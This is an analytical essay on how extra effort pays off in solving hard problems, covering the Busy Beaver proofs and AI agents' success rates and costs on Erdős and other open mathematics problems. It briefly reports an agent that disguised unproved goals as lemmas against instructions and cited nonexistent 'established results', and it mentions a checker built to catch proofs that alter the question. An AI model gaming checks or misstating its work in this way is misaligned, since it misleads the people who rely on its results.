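Within a single method, returns did fall as the step limit rose. The loop detector settled 175.3 million machines with a limit of 130 steps. A second pass later in the sequence, with a limit of 4,100 steps, settled another 55,545. Raising the limit to 1,050,000 steps settled two more.

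The second method has a similar history. The proof runs it repeatedly, with settings that let it track more of the tape. The first run settled 54% of the machines that reached it, the second 48% and the third 34%. The next version also recorded some of each machine's recent history, and it settled 72%, so this modest new idea did more than the previous increase in effort. With still larger settings, the share fell again, unevenly, to 9% in the last general run.

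The most extreme case is a machine nicknamed Skelet #1. It enters a loop, so the loop detector could in principle settle it given enough steps. But the loop begins only after about 5.4 × 10⁵¹ steps, too many for any computer to run one by one. Contributors discovered the loop with a simulator that skips over long predictable stretches, and then analysed the machine's behaviour in detail. By definition the original detector was in a long tail on this machine, but in practice it had reached a plateau.

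#### The last thirteen

The 13 machines that needed individual proofs had been known for a long time. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev, known online as Skelet, published a program that left 43 five-state machines undecided. Eight of the final 13 were among those 43, and Georgiev had marked the other five as easy to prove by hand.

Later deciders dealt with the remaining 35 of Georgiev's 43, so even at the very end of the list, general methods settled more machines than individual proofs did. The final 13 also needed fewer than 13 ideas:

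- Five "Finned Machines" keep three numbers on the tape in a fixed relation. Justin Blanchard handcrafted certificates for them, similar to those based on weighted automata.
- Five "Shift Overflow Counters" each run two binary counters, and halt only if a counter overflows at the wrong moment. Shawn Ligocki proved one case informally and made conjectures about the others, and Jason Yuen and Maja Kądziołka then proved all five in Coq.
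- Skelet #1, Skelet #10 and Skelet #17 each needed a separate analysis. Skelet #10, for instance, runs two counters that represent numbers as sums of Fibonacci numbers, and halts only if the counters get out of step.

Skelet #17 was the last machine to be solved. It updates a list of numbers in a complicated way, and a contributor known as savask first described its behaviour. Chris Xu used that description in a standalone proof. Another contributor, mxdys, found a different proof and wrote it in Coq, which completed the campaign.

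Computing power settled some of the late cases. For some of the 23 machines with finite-automaton certificates, contributors ran an essentially brute-force search for several weeks. But none of the final 13 was settled by running an existing decider for longer. People had to work out what each machine, or family of machines, was doing. Since then, an extended version of the repeated-blocks method has reportedly settled the five Finned Machines, so they needed individual proofs only because that decider did not exist yet.

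The last cases took a large share of the work. The Coq proof has 37,827 lines, including imported files, and Skelet #17 accounts for almost 7,000 of them. The proofs for the other 12 machines are in the imported files, which total 10,553 lines. Thirteen machines out of 181 million may thus take up nearly half of the proof. Even so, a laptop can check the entire proof, covering all 181 million machines, in 45 minutes.

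Lines of proof are a crude measure of effort, and they miss work that the final version didn't use. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes several deciders that the group developed during its two years of work and then left out. Elapsed time is an even cruder measure. Twenty-one years passed between Georgiev's list and the final proof, but few people were working on the problem for much of that time. Dan Briggs only began analysing some of the holdouts by hand in 2010, and bbchallenge did not start until 2022.

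We should also be careful about applying these proportions to lists such as Green's. Simple rules generated the magma laws and the Turing machines, so both pools contained millions of trivial cases. Mathematicians try to keep trivial cases off lists of open problems, so a list like Green's may be closer to the last two dozen refutations than to all 22 million implications.

### The tail at six states

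The smaller Busy Beaver problems gave little indication of what the five-state problem would require. With four states, the first three methods in the table settle all 858,909 machines, and only two machines need the third. With five states, the campaign needed two more kinds of certificate and 13 individual proofs.

The six-state pool has about 33 billion machines. By September 2025, contributors had written individual proofs for about 2,000 machines and had about 1,214 left. Together these make up roughly one machine in ten million. That is close to the share that needed individual proofs at five states, but it amounts to thousands of machines instead of 13.

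Some of the difficult machines also seem to be of another kind. Antihydra, for example, amounts to a question about arithmetic. It generates a sequence that starts at 8, where each number is the previous one multiplied by 3/2 and rounded down. Antihydra halts only if, at some point, the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Treating the sequence as random suggests that this will almost certainly never happen, but a proof appears to be very hard, because the rule resembles the one in the notoriously difficult Collatz conjecture. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6), though they know that Brady's prediction about S(5) turned out to be wrong.

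The barrier is certain for large enough machines. Researchers have built a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory and halts if it finds one. By a theorem of Kurt Gödel, those axioms cannot prove their own consistency if they are consistent, so they cannot prove the value of S(748) either. A solver limited to those axioms would be on a plateau by that point.

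## AI runs over the Erdős problems, 2025 to 2026

Erdős scattered his problems through more than 1,500 papers and many letters. A few became central problems in number theory or combinatorics, while others were passing remarks that hardly anyone followed up. Bloom began collecting them in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which ones were solved and which were forgotten. He expected and wanted the selection effect from the start, hoping that modern techniques would resolve the obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems", as he wrote in a blog post that Quanta Magazine quotes.

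On Bloom's site, "open" in practice means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one, as Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). It doesn't mean that anyone has tried to solve the problem. The open list therefore contained problems that experts had struggled with for decades, some that nobody had seriously attempted, and some whose solutions were already in print.

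The list of open problems was shrinking before AI systems contributed much. During 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, 111 problems changed status from open to solved, or five or six a month. Some of those changes only recorded solutions that were already years old.

### Literature finds and the first new proofs

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) traces the rush of interest in the site to October 2025, when OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems listed as "open". Sawhney and Sellke also list ten other problems for which the model found noteworthy partial progress in older papers, and one whose statement contained a misprint. None of this was new mathematics, and Bloom called one public description of the finds "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found references he personally hadn't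 known about.

New proofs came around the turn of the year. Barreto and Price had been giving GPT-5.2 batches of problems. Price would ask one chatbot for a solution, give the answer to a fresh chatbot to check, and repeat until the argument seemed to work. By 4 January 2026 they had a solution to Problem 728, which asks when certain numbers divide others. Barreto used Aristotle, a tool from the startup Harmonic, to check the proof in Lean. This time nobody found an earlier proof.

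*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives Problem 728 as an example of an open but minor problem that was solved with known methods. Barreto, one of Feng's co-authors, agrees and stresses that the AI solutions to Problems 205, 401, 728 and 729 closely follow earlier human arguments. By early February, Feng and colleagues had listed ten problems on which a language model, working autonomously, had apparently found something new. Eight of these results were full solutions and two were partial.

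We don't know how many of the hobbyists' batches failed, so we can't calculate a success rate from their results. To get one, we need a run over a whole list of problems.

### Aletheia and the 700 open problems

Google DeepMind had already done one. From 2 to 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, a research agent built on the company's Gemini Deep Think model, on all 700 problems then marked open. Aletheia drafts, checks and revises proofs in ordinary prose. Its internal checker marked 212 of the answers as potentially correct, and human mathematicians then reviewed those.

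The graders found 12 of the 212 too ambiguous to mark. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. But 50 of the 63 answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. The other 13 addressed the intended problem, and nine of those problems already had solutions in the literature.

| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of 700 |
|---|---|---|
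| Aletheia's checker passes the answer | 212 | 30% |
| Human graders find it technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| It answers the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Nobody has found an earlier solution | 4 | 0.6% |
| It also settles the whole problem | 2 | 0.3% |

So the success rate for a single week's run varies by a factor of 100, depending on what one counts. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a proof rate, because the 13 include both new solutions and existing ones found in the literature, and nobody had checked that all 700 problems were open.

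Even the 4 is an upper bound. Feng and colleagues at one stage counted nine new solutions, but the number kept falling as they and outside experts found earlier work. None of the reductions came from a mistake in the mathematics. The survey still gives an intermediate count of five.

Feng and colleagues report that the work mainly took up experts' time. They spent the most time on finding out whether a problem had already been solved and whether Aletheia had answered the intended question, rather than on checking the proofs. A Lean check would not have settled either question. Some problem statements had lost a condition in copying. More often, Aletheia misread a technical term because it had not been given the definitions used on Bloom's site. For Problem 75, it solved a non-trivial problem that the site had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but Erdős's wording was flawed.

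Feng and colleagues attribute the open status of the problems Aletheia solved to "obscurity rather than difficulty". An offhand remark in a 1981 paper, apparently written without knowledge of Erdős's question, answers Problem 1089. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Two of the solutions were both complete and new. The solution to Problem 652 follows immediately from published results, and the solution to Problem 1051 is the only one of Aletheia's that Feng and colleagues call even slightly non-trivial. They think the right expert could easily have solved any of the other problems.

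This supports the claim that the early successes were easy cases, and it fits Litt's account of why easy problems stay unsolved.

### Nine formal statements, seven problem numbers

A separate DeepMind team, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), used Lean from the start. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, they worked with all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had written in Lean and placed in a public repository by early February 2026.

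The agent, AlphaProof Nexus, starts from a Lean file in which the proof is missing. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, edits the file, Lean reports the errors, and the model tries again. Ten such provers work in parallel and share a collection of unfinished proofs. A cheaper model ranks these proofs so that the provers return mostly to the promising ones. AlphaProof, a specialised theorem prover, tries to fill the gaps. The search on each problem ended with a proof or after 3,000 working sessions.

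The agent proved nine of the 353 statements, or 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. That cost leaves out the failed searches, which were part of finding out which problems were tractable. If every search had cost $300, all 353 would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per proof. The true figure could well be higher, since the failed searches ran until they reached the limit.

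The nine statements come from only seven numbered problems, and the agent did not finish all seven:

| Problem | What the agent proved | Is the whole problem settled? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Two of three questions | No, the third is open |
| 26 | A more general variant, not posed by Erdős | No, and the original already had an answer |
| 125 | A certain set has lower density zero | Only if "density" means lower density |
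| 138 | A variant of the main question | No |
| 152 | The question as stated | Yes |
| 741 | Both questions, with "density" in the first read as upper density | Yes |
| 846 | The question as stated | Yes |

That leaves three whole problems, or four with a generous reading of Problem 125, where the set could still have positive upper density. (Lower and upper density measure how thick a set of whole numbers gets along its thinnest and thickest stretches.) The two proofs for Problem 12 overlap, because the answer to the second question implies the answer to the first. An internal OpenAI model independently found the result for Problem 846, and a commenter on Bloom's site pointed out that it also follows from an argument by Reiher, Rödl and Sales.

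We shouldn't divide three by 353, though, because the 353 are also statements, and some are parts or variants of the same problem.

Some of these solutions are short, such as the proof for Problem 138. The van der Waerden number W(k) is the smallest N such that, however we colour the numbers from 1 to N red or blue, some k evenly spaced numbers have the same colour. The question, from 1981, was whether the gap between W(k) and W(k + 1) grows without limit.

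A colouring of the numbers up to W(k) − 1 that has no k evenly spaced numbers of one colour can be extended by k more numbers, one at a time. Each new number is red unless that would complete k + 1 evenly spaced reds, in which case it is blue. This fails only if some new number x would complete both a red sequence, with spacing r, and a blue one, with spacing b. Each sequence must already contain a newly added number, because the original colouring has no k evenly spaced numbers of one colour, so r and b are both less than k. The number x − rb is then b steps back from x along the red sequence and r steps back along the blue one, so it would have to be both red and blue, which is impossible. The colouring therefore never fails, and W(k + 1) is at least W(k) + k.

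Problem 12 is less obscure. It asks how dense an infinite set of whole numbers can be if no member divides the sum of two larger members. Erdős and Sárközy posed it in a 1970 paper, and several mathematicians later published partial results. After the agent's proofs appeared, someone noticed that a small change to the construction in that paper would have answered the same two questions.

#### The same agent on other pools

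Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran the agent on conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). It proved 44 of 492, or 8.9%, which is 3.5 times its rate on the Erdős statements. Selection explains at least part of the difference. The team started with 2,649 conjectures and asked Gemini to pick 500 that were interesting, not famous, and good candidates for automated proof. They later dropped eight for technical reasons. *OEIS Open* (2026) adds that OEIS conjectures are relatively safe to translate into Lean, because they mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations.

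The agent solved two of four open problems in algebraic geometry. One of the two had been a well-known open question for about fifteen years. Four problems are far too few to give a reliable percentage, but the range from 2.5% to 50% for the same agent is a reason not to quote a single success rate for AI on open problems.

#### What more effort bought

After the main run, Tsoukalas and colleagues tried simpler versions of the agent on the nine statements it had proved. A basic version without the shared collection or AlphaProof also proved all nine. It cost less on most of them, but two to five times as much on Problems 125 and 138. Extra attempts gave diminishing returns. The basic version proved none of the nine when it used smaller Gemini models, with 100 parallel provers and a day of running time.

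The nine statements looked like a plateau for those smaller models, but were within reach of a fairly simple loop using Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experiment can't show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro was on a plateau for the other 344 statements, because the team made these comparisons only on statements it already knew the agent could prove.

In a sample of its best failed attempts, the agent often packed the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the goal in slightly different words, despite instructions not to. In several others, it relied on "established results" that didn't exist. An agent that keeps failing in these ways seems unlikely to find a proof on its next attempt, but a sample of its best failures is weak evidence about all 344.

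The two DeepMind runs solved no problems in common. Aletheia's pool was every problem marked open in December, so it presumably included most of the problems AlphaProof Nexus solved a few months later. Aletheia's failures therefore didn't reliably show what AI would still be unable to do months later. The later run had a different model, a much longer search and Lean's error messages, and we can't tell how much each contributed.

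### The unit distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced a much more significant result. Erdős had conjectured in 1946 that, among n points on a flat surface, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model found arrangements with more such pairs than the conjecture allows. It used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before.

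OpenAI published the proof with a companion paper of comments by nine leading mathematicians. Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals, "without any hesitation", and that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to that standard. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto called the construction intimidating. Within weeks, human mathematicians had substantially improved on the result.

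This problem was one of the best known on Bloom's list, and mathematicians had worked on it for decades, though many of them were trying to prove something false, so "obscurity rather than difficulty" doesn't describe it. As a measurement, however, one solution is less informative than Aletheia's week in December. It shows that the model had some chance of solving this problem, but we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many problems the model tried, how many attempts it made on each, and what they cost.

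### Tao's reading and the missing failures

Tao's January estimate of a one or two percent success rate is close to the results of the two DeepMind runs. Aletheia's rate was 0.6% for new results and 1.9% counting rediscoveries and literature finds, and AlphaProof Nexus succeeded on 2.5% of formal statements. Tao's description of the successes as overwhelmingly easy fits what Feng and colleagues found.

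He also warned about survivor bias in April, according to heise online's *Creative solution*. He said people were setting thousands of copies of these models to work on the Erdős problems, and the public heard only about full or partial successes.

A made-up example shows how much posting only successes can distort the picture. Suppose a model has a 1% chance per attempt on 20 of 650 open problems and no chance on the rest. Hobbyists try every problem 20 times, which makes 13,000 attempts. On average they solve between three and four problems, a success rate of about 0.03% per attempt. If they post only the solutions, an outsider sees three or four proofs and no failures. A model with a 20% chance on the same 20 problems, tried once on each, would produce about the same number of posts. An outsider couldn't tell from the posts that one model was 20 times as likely as the other to solve these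 problems on a given attempt.

Full sweeps avoid this problem because the people running them fix the pool in advance and report on all of it. Labs could still publish only the sweeps that went well, which is a milder version of the same problem.

Unreported failures can make the success rate look too high, but they don't change how hard the solved problems were, which is why the spring results matter. In April, Price solved Problem 1196 with a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that world-class mathematicians had tried the problem and failed. Tao said the AI-generated paper had highlighted a tighter connection between two areas of mathematics than the literature had made explicit, and that this would be a meaningful contribution well beyond the one problem. The unit distance result followed about a month later.

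Problem 1196 doesn't fit the tradeoff Tao saw in January between a problem's difficulty and how much the AI could do alone. The model's answer to one prompt contained the new idea, though others had to check and develop the argument. The person who wrote the prompt had no advanced training and says he can't verify the proofs he gets.

I think Tao's description was accurate for January but out of date about three months later. The average success rate stayed low for longer than his claim about the easy problems held. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Tsoukalas and colleagues still wrote that most Erdős problems were out of their agents' reach.

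By autumn, Tao's estimated average of one or two percent was in doubt too. Adamczewski and Bloom had picked 68 problems in August for their interest and difficulty, and by 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of them, according to Epoch AI (2026). That is 25 percent, far above Tao's estimate, but it counts solutions from anyone, after any number of attempts, while his estimate was about AI tools alone.

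### The count so far

The latest figures come from Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, who charts snapshots of the database that Bloom and Tao maintain. On 17 October 2026 it held 1,221 problems, 576 of them resolved and 645 not. With the earlier counts from Sawhney and Sellke, Feng and colleagues, and Quanta Magazine, we get this history:

| Date | Problems listed | Solved | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
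| 31 October 2025 | 1,105 | 420 | 685 |
| Early 2026 | 1,179 | 483 | 696 |
| Early August 2026 | 1,217 | 565 | 652 |
| 17 October 2026 | 1,221 | 576 | 645 |

In almost a year of intense effort, the number of solved problems rose by 156, but the number of open problems fell by only 40 because Bloom and others added 116 new entries. Some of these may have had known solutions when they were added, so 156 is not a count of new proofs, let alone of AI proofs.

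The solved count also rose more slowly as the year went on. It grew by roughly 20 a month up to early 2026, then by about 14 a month until August, and by between four and five a month after that. This slowdown fits the low-hanging-fruit argument, but the last figure is suspect because Epoch AI's 17 solutions among the 68 hard problems alone exceed the rise of 11 for the entire list. Some of the 17 may date from the last days of October, after the snapshot. Others may not yet have been marked as solved in the database, where a Lean proof can appear before a person has reviewed it and changed the problem's status. Five of the problems still marked unresolved on 17 October already had Lean proofs.

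Three of the 645 problems are independent of the standard axioms of set theory, so no ordinary proof can settle them. Another 40 have a status indicating that a finite computation could settle them in at least one direction, though that computation may be far too large to run.

If the count slows further, this may be partly because some of the people best able to solve these problems have stopped working on them. Noga Alon of Princeton University, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta that he has stopped trying: "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore." Tao has stepped back from the site's community to get on with other work.

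## Repeated attempts on 68 hard Erdős problems

Telling a plateau from a long tail requires giving the solver more attempts at the problems it failed to solve. After running their benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, Adamczewski and Bloom let GPT-6 Astra retry most of the problems it had failed, and published the failures along with the successes.

### The benchmark run

Bloom's main condition for including a problem was that a human proof or disproof would merit a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. He set no upper limit on difficulty. Epoch AI quotes his rough estimate that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August 2026.

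The pool contains 68 conjectures but only 65 numbered problems. Three of the conjectures give rival answers to one question, the Hadwiger–Nelson problem. Seven problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. One new idea about Sidon sets could in principle lead to solutions for all seven, though Bloom would find that surprising.

GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures when given one attempt, $300 and 72 hours for each. The other four models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 from Anthropic, solved none. A model could solve a conjecture by proving or disproving it. A separate program recompiled each Lean proof in isolation to catch cheating by altering the question or adding assumptions.

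Astra's run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. The two successful attempts cost $218 and $247, and the rest of the money was spent on failed attempts.

OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software calculated its costs at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. At the true prices, the failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this afterwards by counting only solutions that had cost $300 or less, which excluded a $405 disproof of Problem 1. Without the correction, the run produced three solutions for about $37,000, or about $12,000 each, which is nearly the same cost per solution as with it.

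### Trying again

The further attempts used the same pre-release version of Astra, mostly with larger budgets and sometimes with a different agent set-up. These are the totals, including the benchmark run:

| Problem | Subject | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Colouring infinite networks | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Primes that divide sums of pairs | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
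| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Networks that must contain every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Networks that avoid a given pattern | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Various | 0 of 172 | – |

The remaining seven conjectures had only their one attempt in the benchmark run.

All the attempts together cost over $220,000. The extra $200,000 or so produced three more solutions at about $67,000 each, nearly seven times the cost per solution in the benchmark run. If we credit the benchmark run with Problem 1, the further attempts produced only two solutions, at about $90,000 each.

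The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, or 2% of the bill. Nearly all the rest went on about 185 failed attempts, which averaged about $1,200 each, though some may have gone on attempts that crashed, which Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count. So most of the cost of a solution comes from not knowing in advance which problems the model can solve.

We can use the costs in the table to estimate what a single pass over the 68 would yield at other spending limits:

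| Limit per attempt | Expected solutions | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.3 | $20,000 |
| $200 | 1.2 | $12,000 |
| $300 | 2.0 | $10,000 |
| $700 | 2.9 | $16,000 |
| $1,400 | 3.2 | $29,000 |

On these figures, the $300 limit happened to be close to the cheapest choice. A lower limit would have stopped many of the attempts that solved Problems 74 and 126, and a higher one would mostly have increased spending on failed attempts. The estimates are rough because they assume the agent works the same way under any limit, although it could see how much money it had left. The bottom two rows may also be too pessimistic, because some failed attempts on Problems 548 and 571 ran out of money before reaching $700.

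Costs rose even more steeply in another test of the same model. First Proof (2026) posed ten research problems in October, all with known solutions of at most 12 pages, and accepted proofs in prose. Astra on its own solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a system that uses Astra much more heavily, solved nine for $1,888. The first seven solutions cost about $5 each, and the two additional solutions cost over $900 each.

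### How much the problems differ

Astra's 192 attempts at the 61 conjectures in the first table produced 14 successes, a rate of 7.3%. If every conjecture had that same chance of being solved on each attempt, the probability of 172 failures in a row would be 0.927¹⁷², or about two in a million.

That calculation is a little unfair, because we picked out the 56 conjectures after seeing that Astra had failed on them. A fairer test is to count how many conjectures the 14 successes covered. If the successes had fallen at random among the 192 attempts, we would expect them to cover about 13 conjectures, but they covered five. The solve probabilities must therefore differ a great deal between conjectures, which makes the selection effect strong.

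Adamczewski and Bloom did not assign the further attempts at random, and ten of the 192 attempts were at the two conjectures that Astra always solved, which raises the pooled success rate. Giving each of the 61 conjectures equal weight lowers the rate to 5.2%, and the chance of 172 straight failures is then about one in 10,000. Budgets also differed between attempts, but unequal budgets alone seem unlikely to explain ten successes in ten attempts at two problems and none in 172 at the others, especially as those ten successes all cost less than $300. The changes to the agent probably mattered less. Adamczewski and Bloom note that on an earlier benchmark, OEIS Open, neither their more elaborate agent nor a library of papers improved on a basic agent.

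The repeats also make the comparison between models more convincing, since two solutions against none, out of 68, could easily be luck. Astra solved Problems 74 and 126 in all eight further attempts, while each of the other models had failed on both. If one of those models had the same chances as Astra on these two problems, the probability that its two attempts would be the only failures among the ten would be 1 in 45.

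Astra's success rates don't closely follow human judgements of difficulty. Bloom considers the proof for Problem 571 the hardest of the five, but Astra solved Problem 548 as rarely as Problem 571, even though the proof for 548 is short. Problem 548 is the Erdős–Sós conjecture, which had been open since 1962. It says that a network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every tree with k points, where n is at least k. A tree is a connected network without loops.

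The proof takes every possible order of the n points, counts the points linked to the first one in each order, and adds up these counts. Each point comes first in (n − 1)! orders, and the numbers of links at the points add up to 2m, where m is the number of links in the network, so the total is 2m(n − 1)!. An inductive argument shows that if the network doesn't contain some tree with k points, the total is at most (k − 2)n!. Dividing both by (n − 1)! gives 2m ≤ (k − 2)n. A network with more than (k − 2)n/2 links therefore contains every tree with k points.

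Astra missed this proof in two attempts out of three, even though the problem may seem easy once you see the proof. One possible reason is that few routes lead to a solution. On a first look, Bloom thinks that Astra's four proofs for Problem 126 include three distinct arguments, as do its six disproofs of Problem 74. The two disproofs of Problem 1 are essentially the same. A problem with several solutions should be easier to solve in any one attempt. But Astra had so few successes on the other three problems that we might not have seen their alternative solutions yet.

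### What 172 failures rule out

If every attempt at the 56 unsolved conjectures had the same probability p of success, the chance that all 172 attempts would fail is (1 − p)¹⁷². This chance falls below 5% once p exceeds about 1.7%, so that is the 95% upper bound on p. If p differs between conjectures, the same bound applies to its average, weighted by the number of attempts at each conjecture.

An average success rate of 1.7% would mean about 58 attempts per solution. At $1,200 an attempt, that is about $70,000, close to the cost of each of the three extra solutions. So even on the most optimistic estimate for the 56 problems, the next solution would cost about as much as each of the last few, and the data fit much higher costs equally well.

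The bound gives little information about any single conjecture. Most of the 56 had about three attempts, and the chance of three failures is below 5% only if the solve probability per attempt is above 63%. Some of the 56 could therefore be much like Problem 548. The next table assumes three attempts at each conjecture. It shows the largest number of conjectures that could have a given solve probability, if the rest had zero, before the chance of every attempt failing drops below 5%.

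| Solve probability | Largest number among the 56 |
|---|---|
| 33% | 2 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1.7% | 56 |
| 0% | 56 |

The last two rows are the long tail and the plateau, which these attempts can't distinguish. More attempts would narrow the range slowly. To lower the bound to 0.1%, Astra would have to fail about 3,000 times in a row, which would cost around $3.6 million at the same average price per attempt. A solve probability just under 0.1% would still be possible, but each solution would then cost more than a million dollars, so few people would care whether it was a long tail or a plateau.

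Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that "spending more finds more", noting that four of the successful attempts cost more than $300 and that two conjectures were each solved in only one of three attempts. That is true of the five conjectures Astra solved, but attempts on the other 56 have so far cost roughly $200,000 and solved none of them.

### The price of a formal proof

In some of the 172 failures, Astra may have found a correct argument but run out of money while formalising it in Lean.

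This obstacle would be decisive for some problems. The proof that refuted the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in prose, but Epoch AI reports that the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised. GPT-6 Astra costs $50 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A budget of $300 therefore buys at most six million tokens, or five for each line of that proof. Astra could hardly have written out the proof, let alone found it, so a breakthrough of that kind would probably have scored zero.

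The five solutions are consistent with this worry. The arguments for Problems 74 and 126 are elementary and the one for Problem 548 is short, so they needed little that was missing from Lean's library. But Astra may also be best at finding elementary arguments, and the scores aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

Comparing Astra's scores on different tests doesn't isolate the effect of Lean. Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and that test requires answers to very hard problems but no formal proofs. It solved 70% of the First Proof problems in prose and 3% of Bloom's 68 in Lean. Formalisation is one difference between these tests, but the first two also use problems that somebody had already solved. To measure the effect of Lean, someone would have to give Astra the same 68 conjectures to answer in prose and pay experts to grade the results.

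Evidence from elsewhere suggests that the effect was large in the autumn and may be shrinking. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that only 42% of the several hundred mathematical results OpenAI released in October had a complete Lean proof, so a Lean-only score would have missed more than half of them. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra formalised 88% of the research-level tasks in the Autoform-Hard benchmark (Faisal, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra Proves a 20-Year-Old Maths Theorem in 94 Minutes*). Those tasks start from known theorems, though, and a model that has to discover the argument first has less of its budget left for Lean.

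### Seventeen solved by the end of October

Epoch AI listed 17 conjectures as solved by 29 October, including the five that Astra solved. Astra tried at most seven of the other 12 only once, so at least five are among the 56 on which it had failed repeatedly. At least those five were therefore solvable, and Astra failed on them because of its own limits or those of the test.

Many of the new solutions came from the October release, which OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an internal model. The average result in that release used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues put this, very roughly, at $100 to $1,000 per result, which is no more than Astra spent on a typical failure. A better solver seems to have mattered more than a bigger budget. But the average covers hundreds of problems outside Bloom's 68, and the internal model didn't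 have to fit a Lean proof into the same budget. We also don't know how many times it tried each problem, which matters because Astra's cost per success is low too if its failures are left out.

Future scores on the benchmark will need careful interpretation, partly because a fixed budget buys more over time. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra, so $300 now buys 25% more output.

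The other is the selection effect. Once the published solutions enter a new model's training data, the model may be able to repeat them from memory. No model that Epoch AI had tested by 29 October had training data recent enough for this, but later ones will. Epoch AI proposes dropping the solved conjectures and comparing all models on the rest. Dropping the 17 solved conjectures would leave 51. GPT-6 Astra scores zero on those 51, because the two conjectures that gave it its 3% are among the 17.

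## OpenAI's 4,000 problems and the fall of famous conjectures

The internal OpenAI model that produced many of October's Erdős solutions had worked through a much larger pool of problems from most areas of mathematics. OpenAI had published a smaller batch of results in August.

### Ten results in August

The August batch came from an internal version of Astra, and thezvi reproduces the list in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. One result shows that non-sofic groups exist, which had been a central open question in group theory. Another disproves Connes's rigidity conjecture that certain groups are completely determined by an algebraic object built from them. Some of the ten results improve a known bound, such as the limit on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space, without settling the question.

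OpenAI put the cost of finding all ten at roughly $2,000, or $200 each, which leaves out failed attempts. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the team had tried other major problems without success, though it hadn't spent much on each. The only figure we have for the number of attempts comes from an unconfirmed report, passed on by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon, that the team had tried about 500 problems. That would make the success rate 2%. If each failure also cost $200, the whole run cost $100,000, or $10,000 per solution, which is about what GPT-6 Astra's solutions cost in the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark run.

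Tao's January estimate of AI tools' success rate on open Erdős problems was also one or two percent. If the rumour is right, that rate hardly changed in seven months, so on its own it would not have shown that the solved problems had gone from forgotten remarks to central questions.

Levent Alpöge, who later proved the Riemann hypothesis, gave the same ten problems to Anthropic's Claude Fable, with a generic prompt and no internet access. Fable solved five of them in a day. Its 50% success rate isn't comparable to Astra's 2%, because the ten problems were the ones Astra had already solved. Removing unsolved problems from a pool raises the success rate, just as removing solved ones lowers it, so the selection effect here runs in reverse. On the original 500 problems, the same five solutions would have given Fable a rate of 1%, plus whatever it solved that Astra had missed.

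Part of August's apparent jump therefore came from OpenAI's decision to try these problems at all. The model also mattered for at least one of the ten. Henry Yuen, who had proved a weaker version of the result on quantum games in 2016, tried GPT-5.5 on the stronger version about a month before OpenAI's announcement. GPT-5.5 made little progress, but Astra and Fable both solved the problem.

In September OpenAI took on a long-standing question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The question was whether a smooth flow can "blow up", with some quantity growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's team showed that it can, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported. The company used 10,000 agents for 88 hours and spent millions of dollars on computing, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated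 math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). This was the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, which makes the Riemann hypothesis the third.

### 372 results in October

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to an internal model. The success rate again depends on what we count:

| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of 4,000 |
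|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution or a special case | about 335 | 8.4% |
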